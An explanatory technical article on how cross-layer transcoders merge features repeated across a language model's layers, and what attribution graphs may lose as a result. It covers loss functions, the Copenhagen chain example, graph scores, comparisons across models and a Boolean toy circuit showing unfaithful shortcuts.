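# How cross-layer transcoders merge features repeated across layers, and what attribution graphs lose by it

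## How a cross-layer transcoder turns a chain of features into one

A language model often carries one concept through many of its layers. A cross-layer transcoder, a tool for tracing how the model reaches its output, can show the concept across those layers as a single feature. An attribution graph may then show one feature where the model took several steps, which may be a simplification or an error.

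The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers in this field try to establish which concepts a model represents between prompt and answer, and how each one causes the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders to draw these steps as graphs for two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

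### Layers, features and per-layer transcoders

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer has two parts that read from the stream and add to it: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates at layer $\ell$ as

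$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell})$$

Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and everything that earlier layers wrote. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the stream's vector space, and that the further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

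The MLPs are the hard part to read. A single neuron in an MLP tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Dunefsky and his co-authors therefore trained a substitute for each MLP, a transcoder, with far more units than the original and very few of them active at once. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

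$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each unit is a feature. Its row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines its activation, which is how strongly it responds to the stream. Its column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$, scaled by the activation, is the vector it adds to the output. Training minimizes the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. The resulting features are often easy to name. One feature in the small model GPT-2 responds most to tokens such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it appears to stand for European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

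A transcoder of this kind is called a per-layer transcoder (PLT) because its features write only to the output of the one MLP it imitates. If the model strengthens a concept over several layers, the PLT at each of those layers therefore needs its own feature for the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes this as rediscovery, in which separate versions of what is conceptually one feature appear as separate nodes. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, list such duplicates as one reason graphs grow to hundreds of nodes. A run of similar features in successive layers, each activating the next, is called an amplification chain. In one PLT graph, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen.

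### One encoder, many decoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) removes the restriction on where a feature can write. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, reported preliminary experiments with the design, and the version in *Circuit Tracing* works as follows. Each feature belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ there:

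$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then reconstructs the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and of all earlier layers together:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The prediction for the fifth MLP draws on features from layers 1 to 5. (This follows Ameisen and colleagues, who include features from the MLP's own layer; the formula in *CLT-Forge* includes only earlier layers.) Each feature has one encoder, and therefore one activation, but it has a separate decoder for every layer it can write to. The decoders may point in different directions, so a feature can represent a concept whose direction drifts as it moves through the model. The CLT computes the activation once, at the layer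 the feature reads from, and every write is that same number times a fixed vector.

The extra decoders take a lot of memory to train. The 18-layer research model has 17 MLPs, so a full set of PLTs for it has 17 decoder matrices, while a CLT has 153. In a joint post from August 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that these matrices are the main use of memory in training and that their number grows with the square of the number of layers.

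Training fits all layers of the CLT jointly, by minimizing

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The first term is the squared error, summed over layers. The second is a sparsity penalty. Since tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, the penalty comes close to counting active features. The norm inside it is that of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, so a feature that writes to ten layers incurs one charge, where ten PLT features would incur ten. This is the economy that makes merging attractive, and also, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an incentive to take shortcuts. Nothing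 in either term depends on how one layer's output came about from another's. A CLT that gets every MLP output right with few features has a low loss, whatever route it takes.

The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features. On average, 88 were active per token (the L0), and the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

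### From replacement model to attribution graph

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's reconstructions for all the MLPs and computes attention as before. With the 10-million-feature CLT, its most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the test cases. That is a wide gap, even though the cases were fairly demanding. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up with depth, since every layer after the first receives input that earlier reconstructions have already distorted.

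To get closer to the original, the method builds a second version for each prompt, the local replacement model. It runs the original model once on the prompt, records what happened, and makes these changes:

- It adds an error term to each reconstruction, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at that layer and position.
- It freezes the attention patterns, meaning the weights that determine how much each position draws from each earlier one.
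- It freezes the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the stream before a layer reads it.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the original's outputs on that prompt, but the match isn't guaranteed for any run other than the recorded one. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the same construction to an image generator, states the condition precisely: interactions between features are linear as long as the set of active features stays fixed.

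The graph is possible because, with attention and normalization frozen, everything between one feature's write and another feature's read is linear, consisting only of addition and multiplication by constants. A feature's value before JumpReLU is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that one backward pass from the feature yields all of those contributions exactly. Because attention is frozen, the graph accounts for the information attention moved but doesn't explain why attention moved it.

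An attribution graph shows these sums for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens, and each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. Error nodes have only outgoing edges, so whatever passes through them cannot be traced back to its source. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example built with PLTs. Qwen-3 (14B) continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", and the graph shows features for "accountant" feeding features that promote "an", which means the model had represented the coming noun before choosing its article.

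The weight of an edge depends on the kind of transcoder. For PLTs, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, it combines the source's decoder, the target's encoder and a fixed linear map $J$ for the frozen model between them. A CLT feature has several decoders, so its edge is a sum. For a source $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target $t$ at layer $\ell_t$,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

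An edge in the attribution graph sums what the source feature writes at every layer before the target. An edge of weight 3 could come from one write of 3 or three writes of 1 at different layers, and the graph shows both as the same arrow. The separate terms can still be found in the decoder weights. They show where the cross-layer transcoder writes, but not whether a write in the original model depended on the one before it.

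### A two-layer example

An invented model with two layers, no attention and no normalization illustrates the difference. A single concept starts in the residual stream with strength 1. Each layer reads the concept's current strength and adds the same amount to the stream, so the strength is 2 after layer 1 and 4 after layer 2.

PLTs need two features to reproduce this. The layer 1 feature reads 1, has activation 1 and writes 1. The layer 2 feature reads 2, has activation 2 and writes 2. In the graph, the second feature receives 1 from the embedding and 1 from the first feature. The final strength of 4 is the sum of 1 from the embedding, 1 from the first feature and 2 from the second.

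A CLT can do this with one feature. The feature reads 1 at layer 1, has activation 1, and writes 1 to the first MLP output and 2 to the second. The final strength is again 4, with 1 from the embedding and 3 from the merged feature. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the CLT's is sparser.

Now suppose that something erases the concept between the two layers.

| | Original model | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
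| Write at layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write at layer 2, normal run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Final strength, normal run | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Write at layer 2, after erasure | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Final strength, after erasure | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the original model, layer 2 has nothing to amplify, so it adds nothing. The second PLT feature reads the same empty residual stream and stays off. The merged CLT feature read the stream before the erasure, so it still writes 2.

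A merged feature cannot react to anything that happens after its reading layer. The CLT still matches the original when a change comes before that layer. If the concept starts at strength 3, for example, both end at 12. The error terms of the local replacement model do not correct the mismatch caused by later changes, because they are constants taken from the undisturbed run, and in this example they are all zero. Another CLT feature at layer 2 could in principle cancel the surplus, but only if the stream still carried some sign that the concept had been present and was removed. Training on ordinary runs, in which nothing erases the concept, provides no training signal for such a feature.

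The example shows that a replacement can give the same outputs as the original model without working by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues call working by the same steps mechanistic faithfulness. They measure it by disturbing the original and the local replacement model in the same way and comparing how the two respond, as the erasure does on a small scale. Lindsey and Templeton had already warned in a 2024 note that the causal description from cross-layer features "likely differs from that of the underlying model". PLTs aren't guaranteed to be mechanistically faithful either. A toy study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, uses the absolute-value function to show that transcoders can work differently from the network they imitate. But the failure in the table comes from writing across layers.

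The same arithmetic complicates experiments on real models. To test what a CLT feature does, a researcher might run the original model and subtract the feature's writes at each layer. In the example, subtracting 1 at layer 1 leaves strength 1, which layer 2 amplifies to 2. Subtracting the feature's second write of 2 then leaves 0, when the strength of 1 that came from the embedding should remain. Part of the effect is counted twice, because the subtraction at layer 1 already reduced what layer 2 added. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs once, at the outset, and holding the MLPs to those values over a chosen range of layers. In the example, this gives the correct answer of 1. But it also overrides layer 2's response to layer 1, so within that range a researcher can't tell from the experiment whether the original model worked in two steps or one.

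## The case for merging repeated features

Whether merging hides anything important depends on why the model repeated the feature. Several layers may each do part of one computation, or later layers may only be keeping an earlier result strong enough to use. In either case, a reader learns little more from seven nodes with the same label than from one. Ameisen and colleagues chose CLTs because merging makes graphs much simpler. Lindsey and colleagues had set out most of the argument in their 2024 note on crosscoders, the wider family of multi-layer dictionaries that includes CLTs.

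### Why features repeat

One explanation for repeated features is cross-layer superposition. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, and Lindsey and colleagues argue that those neurons can be in different layers. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, two successive layers work almost in parallel, except that the later one can also read what the earlier one wrote. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it may split one step among several layers that compute the same feature in parallel.

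Merging is exactly right for the following idealized network. Its inputs are $d$ yes-or-no features, only a few of which are on at once, and its task is to compute the logical AND of every pair. There are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, but one MLP can compute them all in superposition with only about $d$ neurons. The same neurons can be scattered at random over many MLPs that all read the inputs from one part of the residual stream and write the answers to a separate part. No MLP then reads another's output, so together they compute the same thing as the single large MLP.

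A tool that examines one layer of this network will find fragments of half-finished gates. A CLT can give each gate a single feature, which reads the inputs at layer 1 and writes to each MLP output the share that this layer's neurons supply. The graph then has one node for one operation, and there was never a chain to hide. If something erases one layer's answers, the other layers write exactly what they wrote before, and so does the CLT. (Erasing an input halfway through would still cause the same mismatch as in the two-layer example.)

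It is less clear how often real language models work this way. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model, they found many features whose decoder weights rise and fall gradually over the layers. This pattern fits cross-layer superposition, but they point out that it could also arise if one layer produces a feature and the next amplifies it.

A feature may also repeat because the model computes it once and leaves it in the residual stream. The 2024 note gives an example in which features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), dictionaries that each reconstruct the residual stream at one layer, would show 13 features where an ideal crosscoder would show three. Most of the arrows between the 13 would mean only that a feature was still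 present.

PLTs should repeat features less, since they reconstruct only what an MLP writes, and a feature can stay in the stream without any MLP writing it again. They still repeat some, because MLPs seem to rewrite features that are already in the stream. Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most features drift substantially from layer to layer. In another experiment, they found that features present both in the stream before an MLP and in the MLP's output often pointed in quite different directions in the two places. They suggest that MLPs relay many features, changing only their direction. A PLT needs a new feature for each relay, while a CLT needs only another decoder.

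The growth of the residual stream is another reason for features to repeat across layers. In many models, the stream's norm (length) increases exponentially with depth. Ameisen and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Turner with observing this in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and they found the same in their own 18-layer model. Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that the growth makes room for new information, because it is simpler for a layer to outweigh old information by writing new information at a larger size than to delete the old. Each layer reads the stream only after normalization, so a concept's component fades if it stays fixed while the norm grows. If the norm doubles at every layer, the concept's share falls to 1/32 of its original value after five layers. The MLPs therefore have to keep amplifying whatever the model needs to retain.

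Norm growth is probably the best explanation for the long amplification chains in PLT graphs, and it supports the view that most of their nodes only maintain existing features. But each layer in these chains does read what earlier layers wrote. Merging therefore has to be defended on the grounds that every link does the same thing, rather than that no chain exists, as it could be in the scattered network.

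### The Copenhagen chain

The path of seven Copenhagen features comes from a PLT graph for the prompt `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:`, an analogy whose answer is Denmark. In the CLT graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for the same prompt, Copenhagen features at layer 1 replace the whole path.

The CLT graph is easier to read, and nobody has to identify and group the duplicates first. Merging also protects against what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If the PLT at one layer lacks a Copenhagen feature, the influence that should have passed through it comes from an error node instead, and the graph can't trace it back any further. A merged feature has to be in the dictionary only once, whereas a chain of seven features, each with an independent 90% chance of being there, would be complete less than half of the time.

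In the PLT graph, a set of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other in a chain. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues write that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful to the extent that the original model also works through this mutual reinforcement.

The admission matters because each of the two concepts in the exchange depends partly on the other for its strength at later layers, so the exchange does more than maintain a single concept. A researcher predicting the effect of suppressing the Denmark features would need to know that the Copenhagen features might weaken too. The PLT graph shows this loop as a possibility, though it doesn't settle whether the model itself contains it.

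### Path length and graph scores

Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs by measuring how influence flows through them. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, $A^k$ contains the combined strength of all paths of $k$ steps, and

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

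gives the total influence of every node on every other. They use this to compute:

- **Average path length:** the number of steps from the input tokens to the output, where paths with more influence count for more.
- **Replacement score:** the share of the influence on the output that comes from input tokens, as opposed to error nodes.
- **Completeness score:** the share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output.

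Completeness gives partial credit to a path that a researcher can follow only part of the way, while the replacement score rewards paths that lead all the way back to the prompt. For dictionaries of 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | A capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
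| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Each row describes a pair of example graphs for one prompt, so none of these figures is an average over prompts. The gaps may also be wider than usual, since Ameisen and colleagues deliberately picked examples with especially high or low scores. They also averaged the scores over 260 prompts and plotted the results as curves. On average, too, switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the two scores more than any other change of method.

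The CLT and PLT graphs have almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Path length probably explains most of that difference. If a fraction $c$ of each node's input comes from sources other than errors, about $c^n$ of the influence remains after $n$ steps back to the input tokens. With path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs, $0.80^{2.3}$ is about 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match with the replacement scores is partly luck, but in general, less influence is lost to errors when paths have fewer steps.

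This helps anyone who wants to trace an output to its source. It is weak evidence that the missing steps were never in the model, because a CLT that skipped real steps would provide the same benefit.

Comparing at equal feature counts gives the CLT an advantage, because its extra decoders make it the larger model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the two at equal training compute. The CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others, because they need far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. In the 2024 crosscoder results, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as separate SAEs to reach the same loss at large budgets, but it described the whole model's activity with far fewer active features.

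In absolute terms, the compute needed to train a CLT is manageable for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-center GPU, and that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on eight H100s. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95.

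### Comparisons on other models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues ran a fairer test in their joint post of August 2025. They gave CLTs and PLTs roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2, then compared replacement scores on 260 prompts at several levels of sparsity. The CLTs generally did better, both on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B, though the researchers describe PLT performance as "not dramatically worse".

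They also tried to get the same benefit with less compute by using a skip transcoder, which is a PLT with an extra linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output. If later MLPs merely pass a feature along, this map should do that and make the repeated features unnecessary. On GPT-2, the skip connections reduced reconstruction error but generally didn't improve replacement scores. On Llama they helped, though less than a CLT did. One suspected reason for the limited gains is that skip connections also pass along the errors of earlier layers. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the view that repetition is mostly linear relay, and the researchers leave open what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

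Another variant, the incremental CLT, did better. Each of its features has an encoder at its first layer and at every later one, and the feature's activation is the running total of those encoders' outputs. With skip connections, this design scored about as well as an ordinary CLT with the same number of parameters. Because the later encoders add to the activation, a feature can respond, at least in part, to changes after its first layer. The gains from merging may therefore not depend on encoding each feature only at its first layer, though the researchers were still investigating this result when they published it.

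In Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) provide CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and per-layer skip transcoders for all five sizes up to 27 billion. They report that CLTs generally produce graphs with fewer nodes and edges than per-layer transcoders do. They plot the comparison for a single prompt, an acronym for "The National Data Authority", on the 1-billion-parameter model. Any given number of top-ranked nodes accounts for more of the total influence in the CLT graph than in the per-layer one. Skip connections improved both kinds of graph, unlike on GPT-2.

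To save computation, McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer dictionaries from features that single-layer dictionaries had already learned. At first, this gave them features at different layers for more or less the same concept. They solved the problem by working upward from the earliest layer and, for each feature they kept, excluding the later features whose encoders best matched its decoder. This match also measures how strongly the earlier feature would activate the later one, so the duplicates they removed were part of a chain in which each feature would activate the next.

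In vision models, CLTs have almost no advantage over per-layer transcoders. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured how well it still classified images. When they replaced all twelve MLPs for the token that summarizes the image, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 80.86% with the CLT and 80.46% with per-layer transcoders, compared with 80.42% for the original model. When they replaced the MLPs for every token, the per-layer transcoders did slightly better, with 70.10% accuracy against 68.90% for the CLT.

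Part of the reason may be that there was little to merge. For tokens that represent patches of the image, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that the CLT reconstructed each MLP's output mostly from features of the same layer. It used features from many layers only for the summary token. They also allowed both kinds of transcoder 128 active features per layer, so merging could not reduce that number. The study is a fair test of whether CLTs preserve a model's output better than PLTs, which they hardly do in this case, but it does not test whether their graphs are simpler.

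### Do jointly trained features span layers?

The case for merging assumes that a dictionary trained on many layers finds features that belong to many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that standard crosscoders mostly do not learn such features. Their crosscoders read from and write to the residual stream at eight layers, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B. They measured each feature's spread over the layers in two ways. The first adds up the sizes of the feature's decoders and divides by the largest, which gives 1 if a single layer has all the weight and 8 if all layers have equal weight. The second uses the same formula but replaces each layer's decoder size with the change in the feature's activation when the researchers blank out that layer's input.

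In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 by the first measure and only about 2 by the second. A typical feature wrote to all eight layers, but its activation depended on about two. Features that depended on a single layer tended to detect surface patterns such as digits or closing brackets, while those that depended on many tended to match concepts such as US states and cities.

Demou and colleagues then built a version that ties a feature's weights at different layers together and randomly hides layers from the encoder during training. This roughly doubled the average spread by the second measure, and the number of features that another language model judged to be meaningful concepts rose by a factor of 3 to 13. However, tying the weights without hiding any layers gave the best results on text classification and did not increase the spread, so better features did not always need to span more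 layers.

These results carry over to CLTs only in part. A CLT feature has one encoder and so depends on a single layer, which means the second measure could never exceed 1. But both Lindsey and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues use decoder size to describe how their features spread across layers, and the results do undermine it as evidence that a feature spans layers. The problem is worse for crosscoders that reconstruct the residual stream, because a feature written once by one layer stays in the stream, and the crosscoder needs a decoder for it at every later layer. CLTs reconstruct MLP outputs, so if a CLT feature has a large decoder at layer 8, the MLP at layer 8 does tend to write something when the feature is active.

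### Grouping features afterwards

A researcher could also leave the PLT features separate and group similar ones later. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that clustering features by when they activate could in theory achieve the same consolidation, but they expect it to be difficult in practice because training is partly random and separate dictionaries may divide the same concepts differently. In their view, a crosscoder does the clustering during training.

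But CLT graphs also need grouping. In a graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital" that differed only in the case and context they responded to. They combine such features by hand into supernodes, groups that they treat as one node, after finding that no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. To calculate the edges between supernodes, they weight each member by the share of its input that comes from outside the group. Most of the outside input to an amplification chain enters at the first feature, so this weighting would collapse a chain of PLT features much as a CLT does.

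Grouping has since become easier to automate. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) measure each feature's activations on a handful of related prompts, classify the feature by where it activates, and merge features that have the same role and name. They tested the method on CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B. The graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas had 1,182 features, and the method sorted 458 of them into eight supernodes.

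To test whether the groups were meaningful, Birardi and Paulo suppressed one state's supernodes, amplified another's, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. Across all pairs of US states, it did so in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence. Success rates in other domains ranged from 18.9% for painters to 77.8% for book authors.

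The method relies on how features activate and where they sit in the network, so it could in principle work on PLT graphs too, though Birardi and Paulo did not try this. Grouping would keep information that a CLT discards. If a researcher sorted the Copenhagen graph's features into one supernode for the city and one for the country, the edges between the two would still run in both directions. But grouping would not repair a broken chain, because the influence that should have passed through a missing feature would still come from an error node.

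## The case that merging hides real steps

In the Copenhagen chain, all seven features stand for the same city, so merging them loses little. But a CLT can also merge steps that do different things, as Georg Lange, Rick Goldstein, Kat Dearstyne and Kamal Maher argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. The paper grew out of a one-week research sprint and appeared in 2026 as a forum post and in the listings of ICML, a machine learning conference. If features A produce features B, which produce features C, a CLT may show A producing C directly, with B playing no part. Lange and colleagues argue that the usual training loss rewards this.

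### Parallel layers and successive steps

Lange and colleagues contrast cross-layer superposition, where no layer depends on the others' output, with multi-step circuits, where one layer computes an intermediate feature and a later layer turns it into something else. A single merged feature describes cross-layer superposition correctly but leaves out the intermediate result of a multi-step circuit.

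They suggest two ways to tell the circuits apart. The first is to compare the directions in which the layers write. If the earlier layer writes at nearly a right angle to the later one, they take this as unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit. The second is to stop the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. If the layers work in parallel, the behavior should persist.

Comparing directions is less decisive than they claim. If MLPs relay many features along a new direction, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, two very different directions may still carry one concept. The two tests can also give conflicting results for amplification chains. The layers of such a chain may all write in the same direction, which suggests superposition, but cutting the connection between them weakens the concept, which suggests successive steps.

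The training loss includes neither test, so it can be the same whether the later layer used the earlier layer's result or worked from the original inputs. Ameisen and colleagues hoped to limit the problem by making the CLT reconstruct every MLP output, not only the model's final output. Lange and colleagues built a small network in which this safeguard fails.

### A two-step circuit with five neurons

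The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or -1 for false. There are two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1, and no attention. Lange and colleagues set the weights by hand, so they knew the correct circuit in advance. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

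Layer 1 has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Neuron $e$ is 1 if a is true and b is false, and $f$ is 1 if b is true and a is false, so $e+f$ is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true. Neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for c and d. Neuron $i$ is 1 only when these four neurons sum to 2, which happens only if both XORs are true.

| | A true input | A false input |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1, -1, -1, 1 | 1, -1, 1, 1 |
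| e | ReLU(1 + 1 - 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 + 1 - 1) = 1 |
| f | ReLU(-1 - 1 - 1) = 0 | ReLU(-1 - 1 - 1) = 0 |
| g | ReLU(-1 - 1 - 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 - 1 - 1) = 0 |
| h | ReLU(1 + 1 - 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 - 1 - 1) = 0 |
| i | ReLU(2 - 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 - 1) = 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the connection between the layers is easy to cut. Erasing $e$ through $h$ after layer 0 reduces the output on the true input from 1 to ReLU(0 - 1) = 0. Layer 1 depends entirely on layer 0's results, so this is a multi-step circuit.

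Lange and colleagues then trained CLTs and PLTs with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT recovered the second step. Its layer 1 encoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and it activated only on inputs that make the expression true. Given enough sparsity pressure, the CLT activated no layer 1 features. It produced layer 1's output entirely from layer 0 features, through their second set of decoders.

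In the CLT examined in detail, only eight of the 32 features at layer 0 were ever active, with about two active at a time. Those eight worked as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and set the intermediate values and the final output directly. Each of the other four detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the matching intermediate values.

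A simplified feature shows how a single step can do the work of two. For the true input in the table, take

$$F = \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

The sum $a-b-c+d$ is 4 on this input and at most 2 on the other 15, so $F$ is 1 here and 0 everywhere else. Its decoders can write 1 to $e$ and $h$ at layer 0, and 1 to $i$ at layer 1. The original network has three active neurons on this input, while the CLT needs only one active feature. An attribution graph would show the inputs feeding one node and that node feeding the output, leaving out the XORs that the network computed separately. Erasing $e$ and $h$ between the layers would not stop the CLT from writing 1 to the output.

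### Why extra decoders cost so little

A shallow network can in principle approximate what a deep one computes, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) resembles a very large shallow network because its early features can write to every later layer. Shallow approximations usually need many more units, which should push the CLT toward representing the real steps. Lange and colleagues counter that the sparsity penalty penalizes active features but hardly penalizes additional decoders.

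Their argument rests on the joint norm inside the penalty. If a feature writes with unit strength to $N$ layers, its joined decoder vectors have length $\sqrt{N}$. With separate features for each layer, the lengths add up to $N$. For four layers, the merged feature costs 2 and the separate features cost 4. The tanh widens the gap because it levels off at 1. How much it does so depends on the product of the constant $c$ and the feature's activation:

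| $c$ × activation | Penalty for one feature writing to four layers | Penalty for four separate features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.98 |

When the product is 3, having an existing feature write to a second layer adds less than 0.005 to the penalty, while activating a new feature at that layer adds 0.995.

Correct merging lowers the loss in the same way. In the scattered network that computes ANDs in parallel, using one feature per gate has a lower loss for the same reason that the lookup table does. Changing the loss simply to remove this advantage would also remove the incentive to merge real duplicates.

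The incentive matters only where an early feature can replace a later step. For that, the residual stream at the early feature's layer and token position must already contain enough information to predict the later MLP's output. If attention brings in relevant information between the two layers, the early feature can't use it. The Boolean network has no attention, so it doesn't show how often this prevents such replacements in a real model. Lange and colleagues do report signs in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 that CLTs shift computation toward early layers.

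### Lookup tables and repeated data

One objection is that a lookup table is unusually small when there are only 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible when there are many more possible inputs. If their network had $n$ XOR pairs instead of two, the second step would still need only one neuron, but a lookup table would need a feature for each of the $2^n$ inputs that make the expression true. That is 4 features for two pairs, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. A CLT with millions of features could hold some tables of this kind, but not one for every computation in the model. It would also learn only the combinations that recur often enough in its training data.

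Text contains plenty of repetition, and per-layer transcoders memorize it too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one repeated data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that point as a whole, although the network did not treat it specially. The effect depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

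The Boolean experiment is an extreme case of repetition, since the transcoders were trained repeatedly on the same 16 inputs. But the PLT was trained on those inputs too, and it still recovered the second step. It could have memorized the inputs, because the stream at layer 1 still contained a, b, c and d. Reading the intermediate values was simpler because one feature could then do what would otherwise take four. A CLT feature at layer 1 could have done the same, but the CLT could avoid activating another feature by using those already active at layer 0.

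### Do wrong steps matter if the output is right?

One commenter on the forum post cares about an unfaithful circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and -1. The simplified lookup table fails this test when a = 2, b = -1 and c = d = 1. In the original network, $e$ is 2, so $i$ is 1, even though c XOR d is false. The feature $F$ receives 2 + 1 - 1 + 1 - 3 = 0 and stays off, as do the corresponding features for the other three true inputs, so the lookup table gives 0. PLTs that copied the five neurons exactly would give 1.

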